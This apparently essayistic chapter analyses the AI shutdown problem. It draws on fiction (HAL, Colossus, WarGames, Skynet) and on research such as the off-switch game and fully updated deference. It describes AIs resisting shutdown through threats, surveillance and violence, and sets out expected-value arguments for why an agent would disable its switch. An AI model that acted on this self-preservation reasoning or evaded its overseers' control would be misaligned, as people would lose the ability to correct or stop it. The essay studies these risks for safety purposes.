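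Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, which is worth 10 points. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so it can expect 9.5 points. Disabling the switch first would remove that risk but add a 1% chance of spilling the coffee. The robot could then expect 9.9 points, so it disables the switch.

The sum includes no value for the robot's own survival. If a second robot were ready to take over and never failed, leaving the switch alone would be worth the full 10, and the first robot would have no reason to touch it. HAL also had a replacement, the computer on Earth, but the crew who would be in charge didn't know the mission's purpose, so HAL could reasonably have expected the mission to go worse without HAL.

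Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of argument needs more assumptions than its users admit. An AI may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could count against resisting shutdown. If the coffee robot loses 5 points for tampering with the switch because people dislike it, tampering is worth only 4.9 and the robot leaves the switch alone. Thorstad adds that the argument has to cover the cases that matter most, where the AI's actions would lead to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals an AI might have. He also thinks that tests in which some real models resisted shutdown are too limited to settle the matter.

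He is right that a reason to resist can be outweighed, but it is hard to make the opposing reason strong enough. Suppose the robot expects to deliver a thousand cups, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off for good before the first. It would then lose 500 points on average, so a penalty of 5 will not stop it from resisting. Thornley (2024) proves a more general version in *The Shutdown Problem*. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with its shutdown button.

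Thornley's theorems also rule out the easy fix of making being off more attractive than being on. The agent would then have a reason to press the button itself, which would make it useless for its task. Earlier researchers tried to make the two options equally attractive. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

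### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest making the machine unsure of its goal. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can turn itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

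Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If it waits and the human knows which case is true, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the human a working switch, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. A switch tripped at random, by lightning for example, would be no use to the robot. If such a switch turned it off 40% of the time regardless of the action's merits, waiting would be worth −1.2, which is worse than turning itself off.

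The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. In this table the bad outcome is still worth −20, and the last column adds a human who makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Turn itself off | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
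| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a human, even a perfect one, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to act at once. A robot that is 60% confident would still wait for a human who was wrong up to 43% of the time, but at 99% confidence it would wait only if the human was wrong at most about 2% of the time.

HAL belongs in the bottom row. It tells a BBC interviewer that the 9000 computers are "incapable of error", and when its twin on Earth disagrees with it, it blames people. The plan Bowman and Poole make in the pod is close to the robot's third option, since they mean to check HAL's claim and then decide. If HAL took seriously the possibility that it was wrong, it might welcome the check.

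A robot can also be too uncertain. If it has no idea what people want, it can't pick a sensible action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A machine also shouldn't always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

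Later papers found further gaps. In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. HAL's secret orders would be such private knowledge, since from HAL's point of view the crew were about to decide the fate of a mission they didn't understand. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer if it places no value on learning or doubts that it would learn what people really prefer.

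### A machine that has finished learning

MIRI objects that the robot has a fourth option. It can avoid being switched off, keep studying people until it has learned all it can about what they want, and then act on that. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the numerical example, a robot that could find out for itself whether its action was good would get 6, the same as from waiting for a perfect human and 1.4 more than from waiting for a human who errs one time in ten. A far-sighted robot would anticipate this gain and might resist the switch today, while it still had a lot to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

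This would be harmless if the robot ended up with the right answer, but its designers have to give it a rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and that rule may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has concluded that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is, and they say red. It no longer needs them, so it kills them and makes red paperclips. People would need to switch off a machine like this, but it judges that it has done very well.

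Russell replied in the same article that the example assumes its conclusion. The AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out from the start everything else that people might want. An AI that hadn't ruled those things out would keep some doubt, act cautiously and ask permission. He also questioned whether dodging the switch to watch people is harmless. Watching might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so unless it was guaranteed to do no harm, the AI would have a reason to ask permission for that too. And if the AI's final idea of human wishes were off by only 0.1%, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

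Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning once further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of collecting, even if it is still uncertain. From then on, it averages over its remaining doubt and pursues that average like a fixed goal. He expects that with any rule anyone now knows how to write, the average would be far enough from human values to destroy everything people care about.

Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky to whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nothing can correct, but doesn't take a side. Yudkowsky's argument works if that could happen, and otherwise Russell's does.

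That seems the right way to divide the question. The off-switch game gives a machine a reason to accept the switch as long as people know something it needs and can't easily get another way. It gives much less protection against a mistake in the rule the machine learns by, and people want a switch largely because they expect to make such mistakes. Russell's open-minded starting point would help, but somebody has to build it. MIRI's other complaint was that nobody knew how to train this kind of uncertainty into a modern AI, though researchers have made some progress since. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system that learned to assist people in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals to choose between. However, a Minecraft assistant has no prospect of escaping its switch, so its success is weak evidence about whether a more powerful system would defer.

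### HAL switched on again

In *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), a Soviet ship carries HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, to the abandoned Discovery nine years after the disaster. Bowman had removed HAL's modules without destroying them, so Chandra is able to restart the computer. He learns that HAL malfunctioned because the National Security Council had ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic programming. Chandra blames the officials who told HAL to lie.

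The crew then have to leave Jupiter in a hurry. They plan to use Discovery as a booster rocket and then abandon it with HAL aboard, where both will probably be destroyed. They keep this from HAL because they suspect that it won't fire the engines if it knows. HAL sees something strange happening to Jupiter and recommends stopping the countdown to study it. Chandra finally tells it that the crew will be in danger if they stay and that Discovery may not survive. HAL thanks him for the truth and carries on with the launch.

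An essay on *2001* and its sequel, hosted by the University of Southern California, describes Chandra's offer to stay behind with HAL as a reversal of the Hollywood cliché in which people inevitably defeat a homicidal AI. The scene is also the closest either film comes to the off-switch game, in which a machine defers to a person who knows something it doesn't. But the truth helps only because HAL wants the crew to live in the sequel. In *2001*, HAL locked Bowman out of the ship knowing that he would die.

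## Colossus, "Answer" and WarGames, where the switch does not work

In Fredric Brown's "Answer", a man wants to turn off a machine and knows where the switch is, because he has just thrown it, but he is a moment too late. The story is a few hundred words long, and Telltale Books' *Answer* traces it to a collection of September 1954.

In "Answer," Dwar Ev connects the computers of ninety-six billion planets while trillions of people watch. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks the combined machine whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. The machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Chace reprints the ending in *favourite relevant sf short story*.

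Dwar Ev could have learned little about the combined machine from the single ones, since none of them could answer the question. The first sign of danger is the combined machine's first sentence, and by then it can defend itself. Brown's story is closer to a joke than a forecast, though, and he doesn't explain how a computer summons lightning.

People who want a real off switch face a milder form of the same difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about building the legal and technical means to halt AI development. It points out that false alarms could be costly, and that humanity loses if people press the switch too late. To be safe, Dwar Ev would have had to cut the power before anyone asked a question. To the trillions watching, that would have looked like a false alarm, because he would have had no evidence of danger to show them.

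### Four attempts to stop Colossus

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, gives people more time. Dr. Charles Forbin has built a computer to run America's nuclear defences and put it inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and a belt of radiation around it. Once he has switched it on and sealed the mountain, neither Soviet agents nor Forbin himself can get in to tamper with it.

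Colossus's first message is that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built the same kind of computer, called Guardian, without American intelligence noticing. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The machines begin with multiplication, move on to calculus and are soon talking in a language that no human can follow.

Fearing for their secrets, the two governments cut the link. This works technically, since the computers can't restore it themselves. But the computers demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders hurriedly restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Colossus uses the weapons it already controls to make people reverse the disconnection. Saunders observes in his Fierce Network piece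 that it doesn't resist the disconnection in any technical sense.

Forbin next arranges a secret meeting in Europe with Guardian's creator, Dr. Kuprin. The computers learn of it and order Forbin home. They consider Kuprin redundant and threaten to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill him, and the agents comply. Colossus then puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He wins some privacy by passing off his colleague Cleo Markham as his mistress. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, he asks for privacy every night, but Colossus tells him to say what he requires, not what he wants, and he settles for four nights a week.

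Forbin's team works on two plans at once, using Markham as a messenger. The quick one is to overload Colossus with an altered version of an ordinary test program. Colossus detects the trick, orders the execution of the programmers responsible and names their replacements.

Under the slow plan, crews will disarm the missiles that give Colossus its power by replacing the detonation triggers with fakes, which should take three years. Then Colossus orders both countries to aim their missiles at nations it doesn't yet control. This gives the crews an excuse to work on the missiles much sooner, and Forbin's side celebrates. But Colossus has been watching, and during a worldwide broadcast it detonates two missiles in their silos, killing thousands, to teach people not to interfere. It also plans a larger computer on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave. The film ends with Colossus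 telling Forbin that people will come to love it, and Forbin answering, "Never!"

### Why each failure makes the next attempt harder

The team loses something it needs with each attempt. After the first, Colossus knows its threats work. The governments also cover up what happened, blaming a stray test missile and a meteorite, so hardly anyone knows there is something to resist. After the meeting in Europe, the team loses Kuprin, who understood Guardian best, and Forbin can no longer talk freely. After the overload, the team loses skilled programmers, and people Colossus has chosen take their jobs.

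The machine also learns more from these failures than people do. An engineer whose rocket explodes can study the wreckage, but Forbin can't see inside Colossus to find out whether it has noticed the fake triggers. The disarming looks like a success until the explosions, and if Colossus had kept quiet for longer, the crews would have gone on working for nothing.

The fourth condition, a chance to try again, may help very little if each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the first attempt to stop a machine has a 30% chance of success. Four independent attempts at those odds would give people a 76% chance of winning at least once. If each failure instead halves the chance of the next attempt, four attempts give them only a 47% chance, and even unlimited attempts would raise it to only about 49%.

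The hero of *Mission: Impossible III* also has setbacks, but he stays free to act after each one. In *Colossus*, everyone who might act is dead, being watched or waiting for orders.

### Jones restores the victory, then takes it back

Jones wrote two more novels about Colossus, and people do bring it down in the first, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Five years after the takeover, a bigger successor on the Isle of Wight runs the world under the same name and has abolished war and poverty. A sect worships it, while a secret group called the Fellowship wants to destroy it. Markham, now Forbin's wife and a member of the Fellowship, receives a radio message from Mars offering help. The senders later supply a mathematical problem, which another member feeds into the machine. Colossus starts making verbal errors, then breaks down while trying to warn Forbin of a threat from space.

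This is a shutdown victory by much the same method as the overload that failed in the film, except that somebody far cleverer than people wrote the fatal input. Jones evidently wanted Colossus to fall but didn't let human beings work out how to bring it down.

After Colossus is shut down, the leader of the Fellowship immediately tries to seize power for himself. Then the approaching Martians broadcast a message telling Forbin not to restart Colossus. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), they demand half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. In the words of the summary by its publisher, Lume Books, "Colossus must return", and Forbin's friends restart the original machine in Colorado. At first it sides with the Martians, reasoning that their plan serves humanity's long-term interest. Forbin dies destroying their oxygen collector with old-fashioned battleships, and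 Colossus negotiates a gentler arrangement under which it will go on guiding humanity.

People do win in the series, but they defeat the Martians, with the computer they had wanted to destroy as their ally. Jones followed the convention of victory by shutdown in the second book, perhaps because a sequel in which Colossus simply went on ruling would have had little plot, but he later switched Colossus back on. He may just have wanted his best character back, and one author's trilogy can't prove much about the genre.

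The film's ending may also have hurt it commercially. Pynadath (2007) writes in *Evil AI @ The Movies* that Universal finished the film before *2001* but was unwilling to release something so grim until Kubrick's film succeeded. It then did poorly in cinemas, though its lack of stars may explain that as well as its ending does. The critic Dave Kehr, who liked the film, complained that it had no effective ending.

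### WarGames and the missiles in the silos

*WarGames* (1983) did far better at the box office, earning about $125 million worldwide. It also has a machine that nobody dares to unplug, but this one makes no threats.

WarGames opens with a surprise drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Defence engineers conclude that people can't be relied on to launch, and give control of the missiles to WOPR, a computer that spends its time simulating wars. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for unreleased video games, connects to it by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, playing the Soviet side. WOPR keeps playing after he hangs up, and fills the screens at NORAD, the air defence headquarters, with Soviet bombers and missiles that don't exist.

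David tracks down the machine's creator, Stephen Falken, who has given up on humanity and retired to an island. They reach NORAD as General Beringer is about to retaliate and persuade him to wait until the first bombs are due. None fall, and staff at the bases that should have been destroyed answer the telephone. So far, people have avoided war by checking whether the attack was real.

WOPR is still trying to win its game, so it starts guessing the launch codes, one combination after another. Beringer demands that somebody unplug it. According to *War Games* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, he is told that a shutdown would trigger a launch. The computers in the silos would take it to mean that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and they would carry out their last instructions.

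Engineers call such an arrangement *fail-deadly*. Most safety devices are fail-safe. A lift's brakes, for example, come on if it loses power. A fail-deadly weapon attacks when it loses contact with its commanders. Its purpose is deterrence. If an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying NORAD, it might be tempted to try, and the silos remove that temptation by launching if they lose contact with NORAD. But they would also launch if an American general cut the connection by pulling a plug.

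Fortnow says he would have unplugged the computers in the silos instead, although "that wouldn't have kept the movie going". One of his readers replies, citing the film's dialogue, that there are more than a thousand missiles and no time. The reader's better suggestion is to lower the alert. The dialogue collected in *Wargames (1983)*, a study sheet for learners of English, includes an earlier remark that the system accepts a launch code only at DEFCON 1, the highest level. Nobody in the film tries lowering the alert, and WOPR may not have accepted the change, since by then it is ignoring every attempt to log in and cancel the countdown. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *WarGames* entry remarks that some holes in the plot may show only on a second viewing, and this could well be one of them.

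A game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) saves the world. Falken and David get WOPR to play against itself, and since neither side can force a win, it produces one draw after another. WOPR has the launch codes by then, but before using them it simulates every nuclear war it can devise and finds that none has a winner either. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers Falken a game of chess.

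Falken and David can persuade WOPR without changing its goal, because it is trying to win and they only have to help it discover that launching won't achieve that. Colossus would be much harder to persuade. Its makers told it to prevent war and it has done so, so from its point of view Forbin has no mistake to show it.

WOPR's change of heart is also extremely lucky. Falken says he built the machine so that computers could learn from "mistakes we couldn't afford to make", and simulation of this kind might answer the no-retry argument, because WOPR could lose a million imaginary wars against the Soviet Union and start again. But Falken never managed to teach it futility in all its years of practice, and it learns the lesson with only seconds left. The engineers also don't seem to have rehearsed a war started by the machine itself.

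### Too depended upon to switch off

Colossus holds cities hostage, and the missile silos in WarGames would launch automatically if WOPR were shut down. People can also become too dependent on a machine to switch it off, even if it controls no weapons, as with the AI that Saunders imagined in the electricity grid.

Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, wrote a well-known statement of this idea. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in an essay for Wired (2000). Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society going would be too complex for any human. People could still turn the machines off, but doing so "would amount to suicide". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need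 us* (2000) complained that some readers had seized on this extract, when Joy was mainly worried about destructive technology that copies itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could bring about the same result even if nobody wanted it. A company that lets AI manage its operations moves faster, so its rivals have to do the same, and then everyone needs still more AI to keep up. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. The paper argues that switching the AI off therefore becomes increasingly impractical. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the global financial system as one place where this could happen.

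As people grow more dependent on an AI, they need stronger evidence of danger to justify switching it off. For a rough calculation, suppose that an AI disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and that switching the AI off would certainly prevent it. If switching it off would do 10 units of harm, people should do it as soon as they think the chance of disaster is above 1%. If dependence has raised that harm to 500 units, they should wait until the chance is above 50%. At 1,000 units they should never do it, which is Kaczynski's case. The AI is no safer and no better at resisting than before, but a misaligned AI that behaved well while it waited would give people very little of the evidence they now need.

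The calculation assumes that people can weigh the worst outcome against a bad year for the economy. If the disaster is extinction, 1,000 is far too low, and even a ruinous shutdown may be worth it. But officials would have to accept certain and immediate damage to avoid something that might never happen, and they might well ask for one more week of evidence.

Dependence also leaves people exposed if the machine stops on its own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which a transformative AI, one that has taken over the whole economy, stops working. It might have altered itself to receive endless reward for doing nothing. Nobody can run its factories or understand its technology, and humanity may fall back to a primitive state amid violent conflict. Whether this threatens humanity's existence depends on how much people could rebuild.

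*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a stranger way the same problem could arise. Its AI wants to shut itself down but works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that prevents it from doing so. People come to depend on the AI, perhaps for their survival, and then it finds a way out and shuts itself down. Going back to earlier AIs might not help, because if the newest AI learned how to shut down from a widely publicized discovery, the earlier ones could use it too.

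*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for handing it back to them. These would make interrupting an AI less disruptive, just as a generator helps a hospital get through a power cut. An organization without them might still have legal authority over a system and a key to the server room, but be unable to use either. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for the spare capacity in years when nothing goes wrong, while competitors save the money.

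Jones's books go through both stages. Colossus begins with missiles, but in its broadcast it predicts that people will come to defend it out of "self-interest". Five years later it has a sect. The Martians put it out of action in the second novel, but in the third they have to turn parts of it back on because human society can't manage without those parts.

### The three stories against the four conditions

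The table leaves the later Colossus novels aside and treats a shutdown, and not persuasion, as the attempt in *WarGames*.

| Condition | "Answer" | *Colossus* (film) | *WarGames* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice in time | No. The machine's first reply is the first warning | No. It already controls the missiles | Yes, by minutes |
| They can reach something whose loss stops the machine | Yes, one switch | No. The computer is inside the mountain | Yes, but cutting its power would launch the missiles |
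| The machine cannot prevent them | No. It uses lightning | No. It watches them and fires missiles | Partly. It ignores commands, but the silos are the real obstacle |
| A failed attempt leaves them able to try again | No. The switch has fused | For a while, at worse odds each time | No. The war would have started |

*WarGames* fits the conditions as awkwardly as Saunders's example does. Somebody could pull WOPR's plug and WOPR would stop, but the plan is hopeless because the silos would then launch their missiles. A sensible reading of the conditions has to consider what happens after the shutdown as well as whether anyone can reach the switch.

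*WarGames* has the happiest ending of the three, although nobody manages to shut the machine down. The characters survive only because it decides not to launch, which is a poor thing to rely on but the only hope they have left.

### Did Colossus win, or did people surrender?

An obvious objection is that Colossus doesn't outwit anyone to get its power, because its makers hand it the missiles, seal the door and announce this on television. The AI researcher Pynadath contrasts it with HAL, which was built by a space programme and included a way for astronauts to disable its higher functions. The people who built Colossus for the military deliberately left out any such access because they feared the Soviets would use it. Pynadath jokes that anyone designing an evil AI should look for funders who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

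He adds that a machine with the world's nuclear arsenal hardly needs to be clever, because it could succeed with a single rule: if X does not give me Y, then nuke X. *Colossus*, a University of Southern California essay, similarly complains that the plot works only if viewers accept that both superpowers have irrevocably given up control, and that the President seems bizarrely complacent about it. The essay also objects that the scientists escape blame, though in RetroZap's synopsis, also titled *Colossus*, Forbin at least blames himself for the deaths. On this view, the film is a warning against the foolish decision to give up control.

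The objection is right about how Colossus gains power but less convincing about how it keeps it. A simple device that follows Pynadath's rule would still win the first confrontation, over the severed link. But it would probably not suspect Forbin's trip to Europe, find the trap in the test program or notice crews fitting fake triggers, and three years later its missiles would be duds. Colossus's intelligence therefore prevents people from recovering from their mistake.

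Pressure partly explains why the characters hand control to machines. In *Colossus*, the Americans and Soviets each build a machine in secret because they fear the other side, and the Soviet one is nearly ready when the American one starts. The engineers in *WarGames* have an even better reason, having just seen officers refuse to launch. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the film, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that it was meant to warn against taking humans out of the loop. The general in charge at NORAD loved that message. He told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to remove people to make everything faster, and that there had already been false alarms.

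The objection does, however, limit what *Colossus* can show about the no-retry argument. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI could gain the power to defeat humanity without anyone giving it an arsenal. The film doesn't support that claim, because Colossus is given its missiles. Colossus also needs people to do its physical work. Agents kill Kuprin, crews aim the missiles, and workers will have to build the new computer on Crete. If they all refused at once, Colossus could kill millions of people but couldn't build anything. No one in the film proposes this, and Colossus has made sure that whoever refused first would be punished.

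## The Terminator and Horizon Zero Dawn, where humanity loses and the plot supplies another try

Colossus needs people to aim its missiles and build its next computer. Skynet, the military computer in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, has robots that build more robots, so it can kill almost everyone and still keep operating.

### Pulling the plug starts the war

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) has the fullest account of how the killing begins. Skynet takes over decisions about America's strategic defences from humans on August 4, 1997. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in America. The opening narration, in a text hosted by the digital art organisation Rhizome, puts the dead at three billion.

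The operators notice the danger 25 days after Skynet goes online, but by then it controls the missiles, and it launches them when the operators try to shut it down. It does so to stay on, which makes this about as clear an example of the incentive to resist shutdown as popular film offers. In *WarGames*, by contrast, the silos would have launched on a standing instruction if anyone had shut the computer down.

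After August 4, the operators had no safe choice. Nobody in the film knows what Skynet would have done if they had left it alone. It might have gone on guarding America, or waited until it could win more easily.

Cameron arrived at this version gradually. In *Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), a prose treatment for the first film, the computer decides one day that humans are obsolete and sets out to create "real order" without them. In the finished film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat and decided their fate in a microsecond. He mentions no attempt to switch it off. That attempt first appears in the sequel, where the computer's motive has changed from contempt for people to self-defence.

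### Skynet gets the first retry

The series introduces time travel as Skynet's second chance. By 2029 human fighters under John Connor have smashed its defence grid. Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before she conceives him. Connor's side captures the time machine, sends Reese after the robot and then destroys the machine. In dialogue quoted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, a police psychologist asks Reese why Skynet didn't just kill Connor in 2029. "We'd won," Reese answers, so killing Connor then would have made no difference.

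In *The Terminator*, people get a second try only as a by-product of the attack on Sarah. In Cameron's treatment, she finds the company that will build the computer in a telephone directory and realises that the attack is also a warning. If she wrecks the plant and burns the files, there may be no war. Reese objects that this isn't his mission. According to *The Terminator FAQ v3.20* (Loepelmann, 2001), Cameron filmed a version of this argument and then cut it. Without that scene, nobody in the 1984 film tries to prevent the war.

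Reese is a veteran of the kind of first failure that, Yudkowsky argues, would leave no survivors, but the police don't believe him. Only living tissue can pass through the time machine, so he arrives naked and without proof, and the psychologist admires how clever it is that his delusion doesn't require any. By the second film, Sarah is in a psychiatric hospital because of her violent efforts to prevent the war. Miles Dyson, the engineer whose chip will lead to Skynet, believes her story only when a Terminator cuts open its arm and shows him the metal.

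So a second try helps little unless the people who remember the first can persuade those who don't. Safety researchers who expect an AI to behave well until it can win are in roughly Reese's position, without physical evidence like the Terminator's metal arm to convince others.

In the first film, the second try changes nothing. Skynet's attack brings Reese to 1984, where he becomes the father of John Connor, Skynet's worst enemy. The attack also helps create Skynet itself. The Terminator's wreckage ends up with Cyberdyne, the company that will build Skynet, and in the sequel Dyson is working from the Terminator's chip.

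### From one laboratory to no core

In *Terminator 2*, people act on the warning. Connor's side has captured a Terminator and reprogrammed it to protect him as a boy. It tells Sarah when the war will start and who will invent the chip. She goes to shoot the inventor, Dyson, but can't do it. He helps them break into Cyberdyne and blow up his research, and dies setting off the explosives. The Terminator then asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel, because its own chip could be used to restart the work.

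This is almost a shutdown victory over a machine that doesn't exist yet, which gives Sarah's group a large advantage. They know the date, the company and the engineer. The research is all in one building, and Skynet can defend it only through the single assassin it has sent back. It is 1995, so if the raid fails, there may still be time for another.

Cameron shot an ending that showed the peaceful future the heroes had won. In an interview that Loepelmann quotes, he recalls finding it too "sweet", and a test audience agreed. He replaced it with a dark road and left the future uncertain.

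The plan has an obvious weakness, which Brians (1995) pointed out in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, an essay written soon after the film opened. Brians, a retired professor of English who studied nuclear war in fiction, called the crucial scientist whose removal saves the world one of the oldest clichés in bad science fiction. The cliché implies that people can uninvent a device by getting rid of its inventor, but the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb.

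*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), made without Cameron, makes the same point. A military developer has acquired what was left of Cyberdyne and built Skynet anyway. The raid delayed Skynet by a few years, but nobody used that time to make it safer. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores the third film, the raid gets rid of Skynet for good, but a different military AI called Legion starts a war in its place. Yudkowsky's guess that five more developers would soon follow the first rests on much the same reasoning.

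The third film also reverses the attempt to pull the plug. A virus is spreading through the world's computers, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses the general in charge of Skynet to activate it so that it can clear the infection. The virus is Skynet itself, which has created an emergency that makes people hand over control. This is closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn than anything in Cameron's two films.

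John Connor brings explosives to destroy Skynet's core, but the bunker where he expects to find it is only an old fallout shelter. The general sent him there only so that he would survive.

Because Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers, it is much harder to attack than a computer in a single bunker. But the bunker computer might survive a nuclear war, which would destroy many ordinary computers, along with the power stations that keep the rest running. The film doesn't explain how Skynet survives its own first strike. A more careful machine would have waited until it had its own electricity supply and protected computers.

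### Why Skynet loses the war

Judgment Day, as the survivors call Skynet's strike, killed three billion of the nearly six billion people alive in 1997, which makes it a horrifying but survivable failure. Skynet never had a decisive strategic advantage as the safety debate defines it, because it tried to get rid of humanity and eventually failed.

In Cameron's treatment, humanity recovers because of one man, John Connor, who organises the survivors, storms the camps and teaches people to fight. Dogs help by barking at Terminators disguised as people. The machines are also easier to spot because they patrol at night with searchlights and flashing red and blue lights.

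Time ought to favour Skynet. Human fighters should have their best chance in the first months, when Skynet has few robots and the bombs have wrecked the factories. After that, it can build more and better robots while the survivors live in ruins and eat rats. In the films, however, people come close to extinction early on and win three decades later.

The line about learning at a geometric rate makes this even odder. If Skynet's ability had only doubled every year from 1997 to 2029, it would have grown by a factor of about four billion (2³²). Skynet invents a time machine in those years but mostly fights with tanks, aircraft and robots carrying guns. In the treatment, the original defence computer had nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and robots don't need clean air to survive the last two. Brians noticed that Terminators move slowly at crucial moments and miss most of their shots.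 He thought they had to, because otherwise they would kill the whole cast in seconds.

Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, was blunter about a real war. When BBC Science Focus asked him about humanity's chances in such a war, he laughed and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. He pointed out that the best chess players can no longer compete with chess programs, and that an AI had decisively beaten a human pilot in a simulated dogfight, partly by making split-second shots that no person could make.

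Scharre's comparison fits a machine far more capable than people in every relevant way, and Skynet in August 1997 may not be one. It had been online for 25 days and attacked because its operators tried to shut it down. Intelligence doesn't produce steel or repair power lines, so an AI that attacked before it had its own industry could well lose. That would be a sensible reason for a human victory, but the war would be short. For Connor to win in 2029, the films have to assume that Skynet survives its weakest years and then hardly improves.

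### Horizon Zero Dawn

In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a video game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, humanity loses its war against the machines. The player controls Aloy, a hunter in the 31st century, who lives among small tribes and machines shaped like animals. From ruins and recordings she works out what happened to the people who lived there a thousand years earlier.

Faro Automated Solutions sold military robots that could build copies of themselves and turn living things into fuel. One group stopped obeying orders. Ted Faro, who ran the company, had left out any back door to make the robots secure, so his own engineers couldn't get in. The builders of Colossus had made a similar trade-off when they sealed the mountain. The robots multiplied faster than armies could destroy them and consumed the biosphere as they spread.

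Elisabet Sobeck, a scientist, calculated that the rogue machines would consume all life on Earth in little more than a year. Finding the codes to shut them down would take decades, so she designed Zero Dawn, a plan that didn't need anyone to be alive when the codes were found. The authorities let the public believe that Zero Dawn was a weapon that would save them, and huge numbers of people died fighting to give the project time. Meanwhile, Sobeck's team built GAIA, an AI with a network of underground facilities.

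After everyone died, GAIA kept working, found the codes and deactivated the robots. It built machines to restore the air, water and soil, brought back plants and animals from stored DNA, and grew new humans.

People in Horizon Zero Dawn notice the danger more than a year before the end and even know what kind of switch they need, but this doesn't save them. Of these stories, this one comes closest to the no-retry argument, because the failure kills everyone who could have learned from it. The species gets a second try only through new humans.

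Faro makes things worse by sabotaging the archive that Sobeck's team had prepared to teach the new humans history and science, including how the old world ended. The sabotage also hides his own guilt. The new people grow up in tribes that know almost nothing about their predecessors, so they could in principle make the same mistake again.

The story still differs greatly from the safety argument because Faro's robots are deadly but not very clever. They don't search for the underground facilities or try to stop GAIA from finding the codes. A misaligned superintelligence would have good reason to do both, since GAIA is the only thing left on Earth that could defeat it.

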